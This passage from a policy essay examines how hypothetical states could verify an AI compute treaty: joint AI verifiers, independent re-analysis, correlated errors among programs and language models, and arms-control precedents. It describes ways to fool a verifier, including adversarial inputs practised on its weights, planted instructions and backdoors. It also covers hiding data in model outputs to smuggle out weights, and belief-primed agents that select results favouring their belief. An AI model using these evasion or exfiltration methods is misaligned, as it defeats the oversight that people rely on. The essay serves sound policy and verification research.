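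Under joint ownership, Ardia and Belmark both need the verifier's weights to search them for hidden bias, but a state that has the weights can also practise deceiving the model. Shumailov and colleagues warn that open models make it easy to prepare deceptive inputs in private. If one disguise in a hundred fools the verifier, Belmark has a 95 per cent chance of finding one that works within 300 attempts. It could then use that disguise in every data centre it owns. The states could prevent this practice by locking the weights inside the facility, but then neither could examine the model freely.

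### Four things the states could share

Ardia and Belmark could avoid staking everything on one model by treating its verdict as a first opinion. Every member would receive the evidence along with the joint system's results, and re-analyse them with its own AI and experts. The members could share any of four things:

| Shared item | What another state could check | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|
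| Inputs: the records the verifier read | Whether a different method gives a different verdict | Every secret in the records, unless the analysis stays inside the facility |
| Outputs: verdicts, scores, hashes of suspicious files | Whether the results are consistent over time and between countries | Little per verdict, but more as verdicts accumulate |
| Reasoning records: files opened, tests run, explanations | Whether the verifier skipped a file, miscalculated or obeyed a planted instruction | Descriptions of secret files, and the signs that gave a violator away |
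| The model: weights, instructions and settings | Whether it repeats its verdict, and how it treats invented cases | Secrets in its training data, and a practice target for cheats |

Access to the joint verifier's input data matters most, because it lets a state reach its own verdict without the verifier. Less sensitive records, such as chip counts and meter readings, could be shared with every state. An article in War on the Rocks outlines a regime in which a jointly governed secretariat receives narrowly specified, authenticated records of chip use. Code and weights are more sensitive, so each state would have to run its own software where they are stored.

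If the joint verifier flags 4 per cent of Belmark's records and 1 per cent of Ardia's, Belmark may be cheating more, or the model may be biased against Belmark. Finding out which requires checking the records themselves.

Reasoning records help to find honest mistakes. They are weaker evidence that the model has no backdoor, because a model's written explanation may leave out what produced its answer. A state that has both the model and its inputs can rerun a verdict. A matching result would show that nobody had altered the answer after the model produced it, but a biased model would repeat its bias.

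Cankaya's design keeps the inputs secret while letting each side analyse them. At least three small computer clusters would be installed inside the monitored state's data centre, including one trusted by that state, one by its rival and one by a third party. Each would receive the same files, repeat the recorded computation and check whether it broke the rules. The result would leave the building only if every cluster produced the same one, and any mismatch would start an investigation.

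Such disagreements would be common. Suppose each of the three clusters detects 90 per cent of violations, wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless records and makes mistakes independently. All three would flag 73 per cent of violations, and they would disagree about nearly all the rest. They would all flag only one in 8,000 harmless records, but 14 per cent of harmless records would be flagged by at least one cluster. AI models tend to share mistakes, so there would be fewer disputes and more unanimous errors.

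A reader's comment on the LessWrong version of Cankaya's paper, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, suggests that a violator could keep its violations about as suspicious as ordinary false alarms and wait until the other side got used to dismissing them. A joint verifier with the same error rate would have the same weakness.

### Objections to letting everyone re-analyse

Re-analysis creates more ways for secrets to leak. If 30 members each held one of Rowstron's 80-bit sessions on the same files and pooled the answers, they could learn up to 2,400 bits instead of 80. The treaty could set one limit for all members to share, but they would then compete for questions. In Cankaya's design, a cluster could also signal one bit by failing on purpose, so the parties would have to limit how many failures they tolerate.

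Governments may also disagree for political reasons. Suppose a third country thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Belmark has cheated. Ardia's analysts detect 90 per cent of violations and raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of innocent cases. If Ardia always reports their findings honestly, an accusation raises the third country's estimate to 67 per cent (0.09 ÷ 0.135). If Ardia also accuses Belmark in 30 per cent of the cases where its analysts find nothing, an accusation raises the estimate only to 24 per cent, and a truthful warning from Ardia would persuade few people.

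Belmark can use the same tactic to defend itself. It could commission one contrary report, or program its own cluster to return the opposite result whenever the other clusters' results go against it. In Cankaya's design, either would block the verdict but also trigger an investigation.

A joint verifier prevents strategic disagreement only if the losing side accepts its verdict, and Russia rejected the OPCW's central findings without much difficulty. A false accusation is easier to expose when third countries can examine the same records, as participants in the 2024 test-ban exercise found with the forged Andlantis data. Re-analysis therefore protects better against strategic disagreement when several countries outside the dispute have the skill and access to do it. If only Ardia and Belmark can, other countries are left with two opposing claims.

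Baker and colleagues suggest ways to resolve an unclear finding before it becomes a public quarrel. The monitoring side could ask for an explanation, then check the suspicious site more intensively. If doubts remained, the parties could let the tests release more information or allow selected people, starting with the monitored state's own employees, to read the records. In an extreme case, the monitoring side could demand that some computers be switched off during the investigation.

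Finally, violators can learn what to hide from detailed findings. If Ardia explains that an odd rhythm in the power readings revealed Belmark's violation, Belmark will smooth its power use next time. Baker and colleagues suggest opening some tests to public scrutiny and keeping others secret. National analysis allows both, because Ardia can submit a joint test for everyone to examine and keep a second one to itself, whereas a jointly owned verifier's methods cannot be kept secret from Belmark.

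If the records are kept for later searches, as Cankaya wants, Belmark would have to deceive both the current verifier and programs that nobody has written yet.

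## Experiments in which separate teams analysed the same data

Giving the records to every member of an agreement reduces mistakes only if several analysts together make fewer mistakes than one analyst alone. The xenon exercise gave some reason to doubt that they do, since nearly all the teams failed to dismiss the harmless scenarios. Researchers in other fields have tested this more directly by giving the same task or data to teams that worked independently.

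### Five analysts and one record

Suppose five countries examine each of Belmark's records. Each country catches 80 per cent of violations and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of harmless records. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss a violation is 0.2⁵, or 0.03 per cent, so the chance that at least one country catches it is 99.97 per cent. But the chance that all five clear a harmless record is only 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent, so 23 per cent of harmless records trigger at least one false alarm.

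A majority rule, which counts an alarm only if at least three of the five raise it, does much better on false alarms. If each analyst raises an alarm with probability *p*, the chance that at least three do is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

This gives 94 per cent for violations (*p* = 0.8) and 0.1 per cent for harmless records (*p* = 0.05). Treaties contain versions of both rules. Under the test-ban treaty, any one member can accuse another, but an inspection needs a majority of the council.

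If the five always err together, they are no better than one analyst under either rule. Real analysts probably share some errors but not all. Suppose one violation in ten leaves nothing in the record that any of the five would recognise, and 2 per cent of harmless records look suspicious to all of them. Suppose also that their other errors are independent, and that each analyst still detects 80 per cent of all violations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of all harmless records.

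| Rule | Independent errors: caught / false alarms | Partly shared errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One analyst | 80% / 5% | 80% / 5% | 80% / 5% |
| Any one alarm | 99.97% / 23% | 90% / 16% | 80% / 5% |
| Majority of five | 94% / 0.1% | 89% / 2% | 80% / 5% |

When analysts share some of their errors, detection cannot exceed 90 per cent, however many countries join. The majority rule still helps, but about 17 times as many false alarms get through as would if all errors were independent. The benefit of extra analysts therefore depends heavily on how often they make the same mistake.

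### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem when they proposed running several separately written programs and taking the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1985) tested whether such programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson published the results in a journal the following year.

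Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program, from the same specification, to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million simulated inputs. The average program failed on 0.07 per cent of them, and six never failed. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), this happened 1,255 times.

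Voting still removed more than nine tenths of the failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average of 700 failures per million inputs for a single program and 40 for three programs voting. If the programs had failed independently, the figure for three would have been at most about 1.5 per million (3 × 0.0007²), less than a twentieth of the actual figure.

Critics blamed the shared failures on loose working methods. Knight and Leveson answered that a NASA experiment with 20 programs, which used methods close to those the critics recommended, had also found that programs did not fail independently. They also found that programs could fail on the same input because of faults in unrelated parts of the code, since some inputs are hard for everyone. Two national teams could therefore write quite different software for examining Belmark's records and still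 miss the same violations.

States would find it hard to show beforehand that their analysts err independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for systems whose failures must be extremely rare. Treaty violations are also rare, so states would have to test their analysts mostly on invented ones.

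Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They used 69 combinations of 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. Of these, 27 made no mistakes on a million inputs. But two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

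Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake. Under the specification, a program must test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. These programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 can contain them. Agents from different companies made this mistake, in all three languages.

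Grouping the programs in threes and taking the majority answer cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. One very bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and two better programs can outvote it. But if two of the three share the geometrical mistake, they outvote the correct one.

### AI models that share mistakes

States that re-analyse records with their own AI systems may be using models trained on much the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choice. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

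Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them on different designs. Ardia and Belmark would each want to use the best model they had, so they might end up with two that fail on the same records.

The 60 per cent figure is less informative for a yes-or-no verdict, because two analysts who are both wrong must agree. How often they are wrong about the same record matters more. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures this by taking the cases in which at least one of two models errs and counting the share in which both give the same wrong answer. If two models each misjudge 10 per cent of records independently, at least one errs on 19 per cent and both err on 1 per cent, so the share is about 5 per cent. If they always err together, it is 100 per cent.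 Ardia and Belmark could estimate this share for their own systems from invented violations before treating agreement between the systems as confirmation.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that a majority vote can add little accuracy. The majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Weaker models in the vote may also have lowered the majority's accuracy.

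Yet at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. A vote cannot use that knowledge, because counting answers doesn't show which model to believe. When analysts have access to the same record, the one who is right can show the others why. After the Kara Sea tremor, for example, eight extra seconds on a Finnish recording were better evidence than a vote would have been.

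High confidence is not a reliable guide either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model and three Anthropic models all gave wrong answers to six of 46 difficult science questions. When models from the two companies chose the same wrong answer, they tended to be highly confident. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to accept a verdict just because two rivals' systems both seem sure of it.

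### Scientists with the same data and different answers

Human teams analysing the same data often reach different answers. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The data covered 2,053 players and 146,028 player-referee pairings. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

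In the lowest estimate, the odds of a red card were 11 per cent lower for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest, and in the highest they were almost three times as high. This range exaggerates the disagreement, because the two highest estimates had very wide margins of error. Twenty-two of the 29 teams estimated that the odds were between 10 and 48 per cent higher for the darkest-skinned players. A government would have learned something about the rough size of the effect from almost any team, but whether it was told that there was an effect could have depended on which team it asked.

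The teams used 21 combinations of other factors, such as a player's position or league. Neither their expertise nor their earlier beliefs readily explained the spread in their estimates, and other analysts rated methods that gave high and low estimates about equally well. Comparing methods still helped one team leader notice that some teams may have missed the effect because they had adjusted for each player's club and league. The data gave only the current club, although many of the red cards dated from earlier in a player's career. The teams' opinions moved closer together after discussion.

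Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues gave 70 teams the same brain scans for *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020). *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* reports that the scans came from 108 people making risky choices, and that the teams could start from the raw data or a partly processed version. Each team had to say whether each of nine predictions about activity in particular brain regions was true. *The Failure of Blobology*, a commentary on the study, lists the share of teams that said yes to each prediction. The shares ranged from 84.3 per cent for one prediction to 5.7 per cent for others, and five of the nine were between about a fifth and two fifths.

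No two teams processed the scans in the same way. Teams whose maps of brain activity were smoother, with more blurring between neighbouring points, were more likely to report activity, though this explained only a small part of the variation in answers. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues also found that teams with very similar intermediate maps could reach different answers, so much of the disagreement arose late, when teams turned a map into a yes or a no. Ardia and Belmark might likewise find that they agree about the evidence and differ only over the threshold, but they would have to exchange their intermediate results as well as their verdicts.

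The largest of the three studies had the least success in explaining why teams differed. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams to use surveys from 31 countries to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Some teams gave separate answers for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions in all. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of them, supported it in 23 and said in 12 that the data could not test it.

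Breznau and colleagues recorded 107 decisions that several teams had made, along with the researchers' expertise and attitudes. These factors left 95.2 per cent of the variation in the 1,253 numerical results unexplained. The share of a team's tests that supported its conclusion explained only about a third of the differences between conclusions, so interpretation also added to the spread. The organisers checked every team's code, and some teams changed their results after learning of mistakes in theirs. If a government published only its verdict, outsiders could not check its analysis for such mistakes.

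Engzell (2023) objects in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* that the teams were not all testing the same thing. They could choose among several measures of immigration and six areas of policy, from pensions to housing. Breznau and Rinke (2023) answer in *Reply to Engzell* that they meant to reproduce a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. Engzell's point is more useful for treaty drafters, who would have to define exactly which operations count towards a limit.

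Some disagreement remains even when the question is precise. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI agents received a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and still chose different defensible methods. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 agents tested six hypotheses about share trading and disagreed in much the same way as human teams had. AI models can share blind spots and still reach different conclusions when a question has no single best method.

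Teams agree more on some questions than on others. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, a study of brain measurements made with light, at least 80 per cent of 38 teams agreed on five of seven predictions about the whole group. They agreed less on predictions with weaker support from earlier research. Perhaps those effects were harder to see, or perhaps the teams knew which result to expect for the better-supported predictions. Ardia's analysts could likewise agree with one another because they all expect Belmark to cheat.

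Nobody knew the right answers to the questions about referees, risky choices or immigration, so these studies measure only how far the teams agreed, and the majority may have been wrong. Tests with planted signals can also measure accuracy, which is a good reason for treaty members to keep running exercises like those of the test-ban centres.

### Analysts with something to gain

The scientists had no political stake in the result comparable to a government's. Breznau and colleagues promised co-authorship to every researcher who finished, whatever their team found. A national analyst, by contrast, may work for a ministry that has already publicly accused Belmark, or for one that would rather avoid a dispute.

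Breznau and colleagues found no significant link between the researchers' attitudes to immigration and their results. But *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) cites a later comparison of 42 teams that had stated a position on immigration and worked on the same survey data. Teams in favour of immigration tended to find that it raised support for the welfare state, and teams against it tended to find that it lowered support. The conclusions of the two analyses can both be true if the researchers' opinions had a modest effect compared with the very large spread in results.

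Miao and colleagues then used a short paragraph to give each AI agent one of the two beliefs, and told all the agents to analyse the data rigorously. The gap between the two groups of agents was 72 per cent as large as the human one. A smaller gap remained when the researchers scrambled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes. Each agent tried 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report. The two groups hardly differed in the first round, but later they tried different kinds of models and tended to choose results that fitted their beliefs.

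Across four research questions, an AI reviewer passed 86 per cent of the agents' analyses. Human experts checked a sample of 40, and a majority of the reviewers passed 31 of them. A government could deliberately run a hundred sound analyses of Belmark's power readings and publish the most alarming, without having to forge or misstate anything.

Third countries could not detect this from the published report, but they could investigate if they had the readings. Miao and colleagues propose having AI agents carry out many reasonable analyses and then checking how unusual the reported result is among them. When they applied this to the immigration study by human teams, 13.5 per cent of the reported analyses fell in the most extreme 5 per cent of the range. Each agent analysis cost about $1.68, so a thousand would cost less than $2,000, which even a small foreign ministry could afford. An unusual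 result can still be correct, so a ministry could use the check to decide which accusations to examine more closely, but not to reject any.

### Errors that extra analysts cannot remove

In each of these experiments, any error in the data was passed on to every team. In the red-card study, two people rated each player's skin tone from a photograph, and all 29 teams used those ratings, so a mistake in them would have affected every estimate. Similarly, a rubber mat under Belmark's vibration sensor would mislead all five countries analysing its data.

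A missing record is just as hard to make up for. Silberzahn and colleagues had planned a second research question but dropped it because the raw data were inadequate. Treaty analysts can notice a gap and ask about it, but they need other evidence to estimate what the record would have shown.

Adding analysts also helps little when the signal is too weak to show what happened, as with the 2020 tremor at Lop Nur. Suppose background noise typically makes one station's estimate of a tremor's magnitude wrong by 0.5. Averaging estimates from five stations with independent noise reduces the typical error to 0.5 ÷ √5, or about 0.22, but averaging five countries' analyses of one station's recording leaves the error at 0.5 because all five use data with the same noise.

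## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Extra analysts are useful only if they receive the record, can interpret it and can persuade someone to act on it. The regimes differ on all three points.

| Case | Who runs the sensor | Who receives raw data | Who analyses | Who gives the verdict | Secret at stake | How it failed or held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban | Host states | All signatories | Vienna data centre and any signatory | Each state | Usually very little | Located the 1997 tremor but could not explain the 2020 one; some Russian stations went silent in 2019 |
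| Open Skies | Observing state's crew, with the host's monitors aboard | Both states; other members on request | Each state | Each state | Military sites, blurred by a resolution limit | Worked for 18 years, then lost the United States and Russia |
| START telemetry | The state testing the missile | The other party | Each party | Each party | Missile performance | Held until 2009; a narrower exchange stopped after 2023 |
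| Nuclear inspectorate (IAEA) | Mostly the agency | The agency | The agency | The agency, then its Board | Plant designs, locations of material | Almost all states accept it; stopped in Iran in 2026 |
| Chemical inspectorate (OPCW) | The organisation's inspectors | The organisation and its chosen laboratories | Laboratories and staff | The organisation, then governments | Structure of poisons, names of witnesses | Russia rejected its findings |
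| Warhead measurement | Host and inspectors together | Nobody | A sealed device | The inspectors' government, from the device's answer | Warhead design | Never used under a treaty |

### What else the data reveal

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) draws on Coe and Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is rare. Monitoring has to show enough of a state's weapons to prove compliance, but not so much that it endangers the state. The cases in the table largely support this explanation. Governments share seismograms of ordinary earthquakes because a rival can learn almost nothing from them about the host's weapons. They do not share warhead spectra, which contain information about the weapon itself.

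Aerial photographs and missile telemetry contain military secrets. States shared them only after limiting what the data could reveal, by capping camera resolution or leaving some telemetry unexplained. Sensitive raw data can therefore be shared as long as negotiators can separate the evidence of a violation from the secrets.

In one exception to the test-ban network's data sharing, stations stopped sending data just when it might have revealed a secret unrelated to nuclear testing. The outage may or may not have been deliberate. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) notes that the radioactive isotopes released near Nyonoksa could have helped other countries identify the weapon under development. A Russian deputy foreign minister objected that the CTBTO's mandate did not cover weapons development.

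Records of AI computing vary widely in how freely states can share them. As with seismograms, states can share satellite and thermal images, grid meter readings, and the response times that show roughly where a chip is. Total chip counts are also fairly safe to share, but a treaty might restrict the full list of sites to a few parties. Power readings from inside a building and measurements of network traffic are closest to aerial photographs, which states can share once they agree on a limit to the detail.

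Training logs are most like telemetry, because the developer could explain only the entries needed to estimate the size of a run. Saved weights, code, training data and the contents of customers' traffic are most like the warhead spectrum. The weights are even more sensitive than a spectrum, because a spectrum gives only clues to a weapon's design.

Vaynman and Volpe, whom *The Manhattan Trap* also cites, argue that inspectors need to see more when a technology's civil and military uses are hard to tell apart. States also find it harder to control a technology used throughout the economy and the armed forces. *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but that states could control the development of superintelligence even with imperfect monitoring. That is a good reason to keep the rules narrow, since a treaty that covers fewer activities gives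 inspectors fewer reasons to open sensitive records.

### Equal access, unequal skill

All test-ban signatories can access the same recordings, but many lack the staff to interpret them. Open Skies photographs required less expertise, but few members had their own aircraft. Even Washington and Moscow, which both had excellent missile engineers, needed each other's playback machines to read the missile-test tapes.

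The test-ban treaty includes measures to narrow this gap. It requires the Vienna data centre to help states learn to process the data at home (CTBTO, 2023). Under Article IV, the centre must also explain its techniques to any member that asks (CTBTO website). A country with two seismologists could not easily develop an alternative method, but it might be able to check whether the centre had applied its own method correctly.

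The gap would probably be wider for AI. Universities in many countries teach seismology, but most people who know what a frontier training run looks like work for a few companies, including those a treaty would monitor.

### Dependence on the host

Five days after the Nyonoksa explosion, only two of Russia's seven radionuclide stations were sending data, according to Webb. Russia later stopped New START's data exchanges and left Open Skies, and Iran stopped the IAEA's inspections. Central analysis does not protect against a host that withholds access, because the central analyst loses the data too.

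The loss is greatest where outsiders have no signals of their own, as with calculations inside a closed data centre.

The number of members also matters. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) observes that bilateral agreements like START can avoid gridlock but may break down after events such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The test-ban network has kept running through that war, although any host can switch off its own stations.

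### Agreed facts and disputed verdicts

In *Cooperative transparency*, Spitzer (2019) calls the shared Open Skies pictures a basis for avoiding misperceptions. Shared data have seldom achieved more than that. They showed that the 1997 tremor was far from the Russian test site, but did not make Washington say so promptly. In 2020 they narrowed the dispute to what had caused a faint signal.

The test-ban treaty would not bind members to a verdict even if it were in force. Its conference could suspend a violator's rights, recommend collective measures or take the case to the United Nations. The parties to a dispute could refer it to the International Court of Justice only by mutual consent. The inspectorates' findings are hardly more binding, and Russia rejected those on Salisbury and Douma.

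The test-ban treaty imposes a procedure for handling accusations. An accused state would have 48 hours to answer a request for clarification. After an inspection, every member would receive the report, the laboratory results and the assessments of both the accuser and the accused. If the Executive Council found that a state had abused its right to request inspections, the Council could suspend that right. Each government would remain free to judge for itself, but would find it harder to ignore a question or make a careless accusation.

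### Where the nuclear analogy breaks

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals to control advanced chips much as states control uranium and plutonium. The comparison suits chips, because inspectors can count them, but it does not suit models. The theft of 8 kilograms of plutonium may leave a gap in the plant's accounts, whereas a thief who copies a terabyte of model weights leaves the original in place. A state that promises to delete a model also cannot easily prove that it kept no copy.

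A host can also smuggle out a copy of a model by hiding it in the answers a model produces. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that if checkers tolerate small differences when they rerun a model's answers, a host could hide about a tenth of a bit in each token. A data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

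Copying also helps honest analysts, because many teams can receive identical copies of a training record and rerun the same calculation, whereas nobody can repeat a missile's flight exactly.

Violations of an AI agreement may also be matters of degree. According to Liang, the states that negotiated the test ban understood it to cover any explosion with a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, so one confirmed explosion of any size would break it. Belmark's training run, by contrast, was legal at 20 per cent utilisation and illegal at 40. START also had numerical limits, backed by detailed counting rules, but a tonne of throw-weight means the same thing over time, whereas the same number of operations produces a more capable model as algorithms improve.

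Evidence about what a model might do is even weaker. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. Experts have no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI before they occur. Research into the inner workings of neural networks does not yet provide evidence that all experts would accept.

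Time may be the most serious difference for national analysis. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development when one is six months behind the other. Both keep adding computing power during the pause. If the follower secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. If it resumes after a year, it needs only 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months.

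The leader has to discover the secret work and respond within that window. In Gan's example, a 32 per cent chance of discovery in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable, although a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. As the window shrinks, maintaining that 32 per cent chance takes more monitoring. After about 19 months of pause, the window falls below 6.9 months, and the monitoring then costs more than the countries gain from cooperating.

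This calculation assumes that findings are true and that the response is immediate. In 1997, 80 days passed between the Kara Sea tremor and the CIA's published change of mind. A dispute of that length would shorten the window by about 2.6 months. By interpolation between Gan's figures, the agreement would then stop being worthwhile after about nine months instead of 19. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the exact dates mean little. But as long as computing power keeps growing during a pause, each week spent arguing about evidence uses up a larger share of the time left to respond.

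Treaty rules can also fall behind technology. Under the test-ban treaty, even a technical change that nobody opposes could take 420 days: 60 for the director-general's evaluation, 90 for the Executive Council's, 90 for objections and 180 before it takes effect. Computing power doubles every six months in Gan's model, so it would grow almost fivefold in that time.

### A mixed arrangement

The cases suggest dividing the evidence into outer data and inner records. Every member of an agreement between Ardia, Belmark and other states would receive the outer data: satellite images, meter readings, chip totals, power readings at an agreed sampling rate, and hashes of the more sensitive records. Sensors inside Belmark would sign their readings at the source. The inner records, such as weights, code, logs and customers' traffic, would stay with Belmark until somebody challenged them, and would then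 go only to the secure facility.

A common technical body would analyse both kinds of evidence and send every member its findings, methods and margins of error. Any member could run its own software on the same records, within a shared limit on how much information may leave the facility. The technical body could also repeat some of the safety tests Belmark ran on its own models, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, and compare the results with those Belmark reported.

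The states would have to develop much of this equipment together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) argues that joint work on verification tools could make rivals more willing to trust and use them. It also warns that some tools may reveal properties of a model that its developers did not know about, and that this could help a rival more than the model's owner. Researchers from China and the West have begun to study the problem together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) draw on past cooperation to explore what the United States and China could verify.

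The inner layer is the least ready. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that confidential computing on AI chips did not yet support work spread across several chips, but frontier training uses hundreds or thousands. Until that changed, the parties would have to rely more on guarded buildings and network equipment.

### How it would cope with past failures

This arrangement would avoid the dispute over sharing Open Skies images with a former member. The outer data would be harmless enough for anyone to see, and a state that left would have only hashes of Belmark's secret records. Belmark could still leave for other reasons, and nobody could then force it to reveal the records behind those hashes.

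It would also reduce the problem of a false telemetry key. Belmark would have to hash the description of each record along with the record itself. If the description were wrong, a rerun based on it would usually fail to match.

Missing data would be harder to deal with. Members would notice a break in the stream of hashes, but an ordinary hardware failure could cause one. Cankaya and colleagues put the normal rate at about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day for 200,000 chips. If these failures are independent, the daily number would typically vary by about 10, the square root of 96. A day with 105 failures would be unremarkable, but one with 140 would need an explanation. The treaty could require Belmark to show by other means what the machines that stopped reporting had been doing. The test-ban treaty has a similar requirement for states that restrict an inspection team's access.

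In disputes like those over Salisbury and Douma, sharing raw data for independent national analysis would help other governments decide whom to believe, though the accused state could still reject the findings.

A hidden data centre would be comparable to the faint tremor at Lop Nur. It would provide no internal records to examine, and data collected from outside might show only a warm warehouse. To identify it, Ardia would need chip accounting, its own intelligence or a site visit.

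The secure facility could also end up like the warhead detectors, which worked in demonstrations but never became part of a treaty. If each side supplied its own computers, there would be less need to trust a single machine, but each side would still have to trust the walls, cables and guards around them.

The parties could agree in advance that a serious unexplained mismatch would shut down the affected chips during the review. Arguments over evidence would then use up less of Ardia's response time, at least at declared sites. But Ardia could raise false alarms to slow Belmark's permitted work. The treaty would need a penalty for abuse, like the one for test-ban inspections, and a limit on how long the chips could stay off.
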